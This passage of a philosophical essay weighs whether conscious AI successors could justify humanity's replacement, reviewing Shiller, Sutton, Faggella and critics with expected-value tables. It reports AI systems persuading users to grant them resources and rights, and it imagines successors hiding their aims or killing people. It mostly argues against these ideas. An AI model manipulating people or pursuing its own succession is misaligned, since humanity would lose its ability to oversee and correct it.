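| Uploaded human minds | Strong | Strong | Strong | Through individual minds and culture | Yes |
| Mind children who take up our work | Strong | Strong at first | Strong at first | Cultural | Largely |
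| An AI with other aims | Strong | Weak | Only where useful | Through training | Parts of science only |
| Aliens who never heard of us | None | Similar at most by coincidence | Similar at most by coincidence | None | No |
| Frick's separate generations | None | Only what biology supplies | None passed on | Biological | Hardly at all |

These are rough judgments, but they show how a partial human-history reading would work. Let *s* be the share of an achievement's value that depends on its belonging to our history, and let *k*, from 0 to 1, be the degree to which its makers continue that history. If conscious successors achieved exactly as much as humans would have, their achievements would be worth

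(1 − *s*) + *sk*

times as much as those of human descendants who fully continued our history. If *s* is one half and *k* is 0.6, the figure is 80%. For the aliens who never heard of us, it is 50%. On a pure human-history reading, *s* is 1 and everything depends on *k*.

### Inheritance or only a cause

The grades for AI successors depend on the assumption that training on human culture can be a way of inheriting it. Someone might object that the culture only causes the AI to turn out as it does, just as asbestos can cause a miner's illness without the illness continuing the history of asbestos. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, which sounds more like a physical effect than like inheriting a culture.

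How a successor acquires human culture doesn't by itself settle whether it counts as part of human history, because human children also acquire their culture through causes they don't choose. A baby learns its first language from the sounds around it, and its parents' smiles and frowns shape what it does next. Asbestos and books can both change people, but the important difference is that a book has content. If Darwin had reached another conclusion, a reader of his work, human or artificial, would have learned something else.

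A successor inherits a tradition by treating some of its content as a guide to what the successor itself should do, not just by knowing that content. A burglar who studies a family's diaries before robbing the house may know the family's history better than the grandchildren do, without carrying on anything the family cared about. An heir can also criticize the tradition. A physicist inherits Newton's work when she finds a mistake in it and thinks the mistake should be corrected.

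Training can produce an heir by this test, but doesn't guarantee one. A model that has read enough mathematics may imitate both a valid proof and a common mistake. It has inherited a standard of proof only if it uses the difference between them to correct its own work. Systems that find proofs and repair their errors already do something like this, though a sceptic could say they follow the standard only because training rewarded them for it. Many students also follow it for rewards at first, and most of them end up caring whether a proof is right.

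Justice requires more than an archive, because libraries hold the writings of both slaveholders and abolitionists. A model, like a historian, can learn to reproduce either side's arguments. To inherit the struggle against slavery, a successor would have to side with the abolitionists in how it treated others, and be able to recognize new forms of the same wrong. Living people can help it learn this by arguing with it and correcting it. An AI with only the archive would have to work out for itself which of our standards were worth keeping.

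## Whether the argument supports replacing humanity

If people could build a conscious successor that continued humanity's unfinished work and did it better than we ever could, anyone who thinks the highest achievements matter most might wonder whether humanity should make way for it. Several writers do want AI to succeed us, though they mostly argue from happiness, consciousness or the history of the universe rather than from Parfit's ideal goods.

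### Shiller's argument from better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should eventually bring about our own extinction so that artificial creatures can use our resources to live better lives. His argument has four main premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
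2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human faults such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and effort that keep human beings alive would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures, and humanity could die out in relative comfort.

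Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. He defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, by comparing it with a principle that few people reject: we should not make ourselves better off if future generations would lose far more than we gain. A generation that pollutes may make no future person worse off, because its choices also change who is born, as in Parfit's example. But it still brings into existence a worse-off population than it could have. Shiller thinks that if this is wrong, we also have a reason to bring about the better-off population when doing so requires little sacrifice.

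This is persuasive when both populations are our descendants, but Shiller extends "future generations" to include machines. He cites Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life, out of the children they could have, and he thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is made of silicon. Someone who thinks we owe our descendants a good future partly because they are *ours* could accept the principle for human children but doubt that it covers machines.

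He rules out force and suicide, and doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. Humanity would instead disappear because people chose to have artificial children, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. He calls this "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but leaves open whether we have a duty to do it. He also allows that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, rejecting at least one premise because they find the conclusion unacceptable.

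Voluntary extinction would be hard to achieve because nearly everyone, and nearly all of their descendants, would have to agree to it. If one in a thousand of the world's eight billion people kept having large enough families, those eight million would be enough to continue the species. Even if every couple had only one child, the population would halve each generation and take about 33 generations, or more than 800 years, to fall to one person.

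### Putting achievements in place of better lives

We can adapt Shiller's argument for Parfit's second group by replacing well-being with achievement. The third premise is then that we should bring about much higher achievements when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves. The fourth is that successors would achieve more if humanity were gone.

That last claim is hard to defend. If we are adding up happiness, the resources that support people could have supported happier beings. But if only the highest point counts, and humanity and its successors coexist, the highest point anyone reaches is max(*h*, *o*), which can't be lower than *o*. Human survival would lower the peak only if people hindered the successors.

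People wouldn't need to hinder AI successors for long. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so successors that could build in space could leave us the entire planet and give up almost none of the Sun's energy. People might slow them down while both still depended on the same power stations, but a delay of a few centuries is very short compared with a billion years. Shiller says that keeping a token number of people in small communities, for the sake of diversity, would fit the spirit of his proposal. If we care about achievements, that exception means humanity wouldn't need to go extinct.

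The adapted argument has one advantage over arguments that add up welfare. Hendrycks connects what he calls the temptation of replacement with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with wonderful lives. Someone who accepts this claim might have a reason to replace us with an enormous number of barely contented machines. Someone who believes in ideal goods doesn't have this reason, because adding more mediocre minds doesn't amount to a great discovery.

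Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections make our lives better, and cites Bradford's work on the value of doing difficult things. He replies that we could design artificial creatures with whatever imperfections were best for them, such as a limited lifespan or a tendency to fail in love. He concedes that overcoming limits we impose on ourselves may be worth less than overcoming limits from outside. But limits that people built into a successor would be imposed on it from outside, much as evolution's limits are imposed on us.

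Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to build new creatures without our faults than to remove those faults from human bodies, which are hard to repair and would still need a lot of food and space. This is reasonable, but difficulty and resources matter less if the aim is to reach the highest level of achievement at some time in a very long future. Altered human descendants could reach the same level more slowly, and they would more clearly continue human history.

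### What Sutton and Faggella propose

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, presents succession mainly as a prediction. In 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organization can impose a single view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable.

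Even if all four steps are right, succession could still be bad, as Sutton acknowledges. His conclusion also allows for human survival, because our successors might be augmented people, and other beings could gain most of the power without humanity dying out.

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the change. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he thinks that understanding how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also places AI in a history of the universe that runs from dust and stars to planets, then to life, and now to designed beings. His talk *The future of AI* (2026) describes AI as the next big step in that history, to be met with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

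Creating a mind greater than ours might well be the greatest thing people had ever done, and it would be an achievement of human history on any reading. But that achievement would be complete once the successor existed, so people could be proud of it without having to die out to make room for the successor.

Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. We can choose how to feel about AIs, and to some extent how to bring them up, but calling a machine our child doesn't make it continue our work. Patel replied that kinship would not be enough, because we would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis even though the Nazis were human. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that we should avoid feeling entitled to run the future, but that change should be voluntary,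 not imposed by some people on others.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thinks that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves and that people should not resist the rise of AI. The first claim may be right if the systems are conscious, but it gives the second only limited support, because we could free AI systems without leaving them everything we own.

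Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who organizes meetings on what he calls a "worthy successor", goes further. In a news item reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would "gladly prefer" that it, not humanity, determine the future of life. His notes for *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, an interview with the AI researcher Joscha Bach, describe a search for intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He titled his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

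Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports the argument Faggella made at a symposium in New York. He compared the capacity for experience and moral value, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? His argument is close to the neutral reading, with consciousness in place of achievement. But one torch can light another without going out, so the comparison supports making conscious successors much better than it supports ending humanity.

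Faggella's worthy successor would *steer* the future, but people could still live in it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends such an arrangement. AIs that could reason carefully about ethics would make most high-stakes decisions, while humans might keep control of resources near home. Before any handover, the AIs would have to show that they weren't secretly pursuing other aims, that they would change their values for good reasons, and that they had made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company. If they were wiser than we are, they might help create a more just community that included us.

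### Why succession appeals to people

Jan Kulveit thinks that ideas like these could spread whether or not they are true. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he argues that many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic and also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes of a great transition. The belief builds on older ideas, such as that progress is inevitable or that AIs are our children.

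This may explain why some people find succession attractive, but it can't show that they are wrong, and Kulveit's essay mostly sets that question aside. Shiller offers a similar explanation for the other side, that people are reluctant to accept his conclusion because they are attached to their own existence. Both explanations are plausible, so each side has some reason to distrust its own feelings and look at the arguments.

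Kulveit raises some direct objections in an appendix. He thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the kinds likely to happen by default are good. He also thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, so any decision to hand over the world should wait until they have. In the terms of the achievements argument, *h* may be much higher than people who despair of humanity think.

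He also objects that some versions of ChatGPT had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without making much progress in moral philosophy. This is a problem for Faggella's test, because a more capable system could get us to "gladly prefer" it by being persuasive rather than worthy.

### Killing and displacing people

Even if replacing humanity with AI would lead to better science and art, nobody would be entitled to kill people to do it. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even though it is better for five people to live than for one. Killing someone so that a greater symphony could exist would be even harder to defend. Consequentialists may reject any separate rule against killing, but they still have to count the eight billion deaths, which an estimate of future achievements leaves out.

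People can also lose their place in the world without being killed. Hendrycks warns that humanity could be replaced as people stand by and economic forces gradually erode their influence. European colonists often justified taking land by claiming they would use it more productively, and few people now think larger harvests excused them. Without Shiller's ban on force, his premise about resources could excuse similar seizures on a much larger scale.

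A violent succession would also fail by the standard of Parfit's second group, since justice is one of the three ideal goods. Successors that killed everyone might excel at physics and music, but their civilization would have begun with the worst injustice in history. Later generations could perhaps become just, as some countries founded on conquest have become much fairer. But those countries can return land or at least apologize to the descendants of the people they wronged, and human extinction would leave no descendants. Killing billions of weaker beings for their own ends would also be strong evidence that the machines weren't going to build a wholly just community.

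### Preferring our own kind

Nina Panickssery's objection would apply even to a peaceful replacement. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilize her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. The objection is compatible with the neutral reading, because someone can accept that a stranger's work is just as valuable and still refuse to give up their family for it.

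Shiller thinks that attachment to our species is like bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Hardwired preferences aren't always good, since people may also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents. But most of us still endorse love for our families after thinking about it, and this love has limits. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not harm the stranger's child to get hers into a better school. If partiality towards humanity is similar, it permits us to refuse to die out, but not to torment conscious machines or prevent them from achieving anything.

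Panickssery accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next. She contrasts chimps evolving into humans with chimps raising llamas that become clever and good, then peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She also thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

A successor might claim that its greater abilities give its interests more weight than ours. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether beings that could reason or flourish far better than we can would deserve more moral consideration. He suggests that the theories behind this idea should probably take an egalitarian form, which makes it harder to infer higher standing from greater ability. Parfit's premise about value doesn't support that inference, because it ranks achievements, not the people who make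 them. Einstein's achievements in physics, for example, didn't give him a greater right to life than his neighbours.

Sigal Samuel objects in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Her point counts against Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, since the universe has no point of view. But it doesn't show that human achievements are worth more than a successor's, because things could also be valuable to a conscious successor.

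### Four outcomes compared

An example with invented numbers helps show when the achievements argument favours succession. Suppose humanity would add achievements worth 100 points if it survived without successors, and good successors would add 150. Science, art and justice each contribute a third of the points. Let *q* be the probability that the successors are good, meaning that they are conscious and pursue the ideal goods. If they aren't, they add nothing. On the neutral reading, a peaceful succession then has an expected value of 150*q*. Violent successors get no points for justice, so a violent succession has an expected value of 100*q*.

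For the human-history reading, we can reuse the earlier figures for peaceful successors. Half the value of their achievements depends on belonging to our history, and they continue that history to a degree of 0.6, so their achievements keep 80% of their value. Violent successors break with most of what they inherited and continue our history only to a degree of 0.2, so their achievements keep 60%. Peaceful succession is then worth 120*q* and violent succession 60*q*.

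| Outcome | Reading | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 70% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives without successors | Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Peaceful succession | Neutral | 30 | 75 | 105 | 135 |
| Peaceful succession | Human-history | 24 | 60 | 84 | 108 |
| Violent succession | Neutral | 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Violent succession | Human-history | 12 | 30 | 42 | 54 |
| Extinction with no successors | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

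On the neutral reading, peaceful succession is worth more than human survival when *q* exceeds two thirds. On the human-history reading, *q* must exceed five sixths. If *all* the value depended on belonging to human history, peaceful succession would be worth at most 90 points and would never be worth more than survival. These thresholds are demanding because the successors must both be conscious and pursue the ideal goods. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that the successors would be conscious, and an 80% chance that conscious successors would pursue those goods, would put *q* at 64% and should still prefer survival on either reading.

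Both kinds of succession score above an empty world whenever *q* is greater than zero. Someone can therefore hope that successors carry on after an unavoidable extinction, as Panickssery does, without wanting them to replace us. This ranking assumes that bad successors add nothing. If they might create enormous suffering, an empty world could be better.

The thresholds also depend on how well we expect humanity to do. If survivors would on average add only 50 points, peaceful succession would overtake survival at one third on the neutral reading, and violent succession would do so at one half. The second result is a good reason not to use the scores to guide action, because they measure achievements and leave out the people whom violent successors would kill.

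### Waiting to find out

Replacement would probably be irreversible, because once everyone had died, nobody could take the world back from disappointing successors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset those goals. Humanity could hand over many decisions and still keep some of this ability, but it would lose all of it by dying out.

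Suppose that *q* is 70% and that we accept the neutral reading. Replacing humanity now would be worth 105 points, slightly more than survival. But if we could wait and learn whether the successors were good, we could choose succession if they were and survival if they weren't. The expected value would be

0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 100 = 135.

Waiting is also risky, since humanity might be destroyed in the meantime. With these numbers, waiting is still better if the chance of getting through that period is above 78%. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century leaves an 83% chance of avoiding one, so it would be worth waiting a century to learn whether the successors were conscious. This calculation assumes that researchers would eventually find out. If they never could, waiting would expose humanity to that risk for no benefit.

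We could reduce that risk by building successors that would take over only if humanity died out, much as Lavazza and Vilaça propose. If the successors survived whatever destroyed us, the value of waiting would rise from about 112 points, after allowing for Ord's risk, to 130. People would also have a century to work alongside the successors and learn what they cared about.
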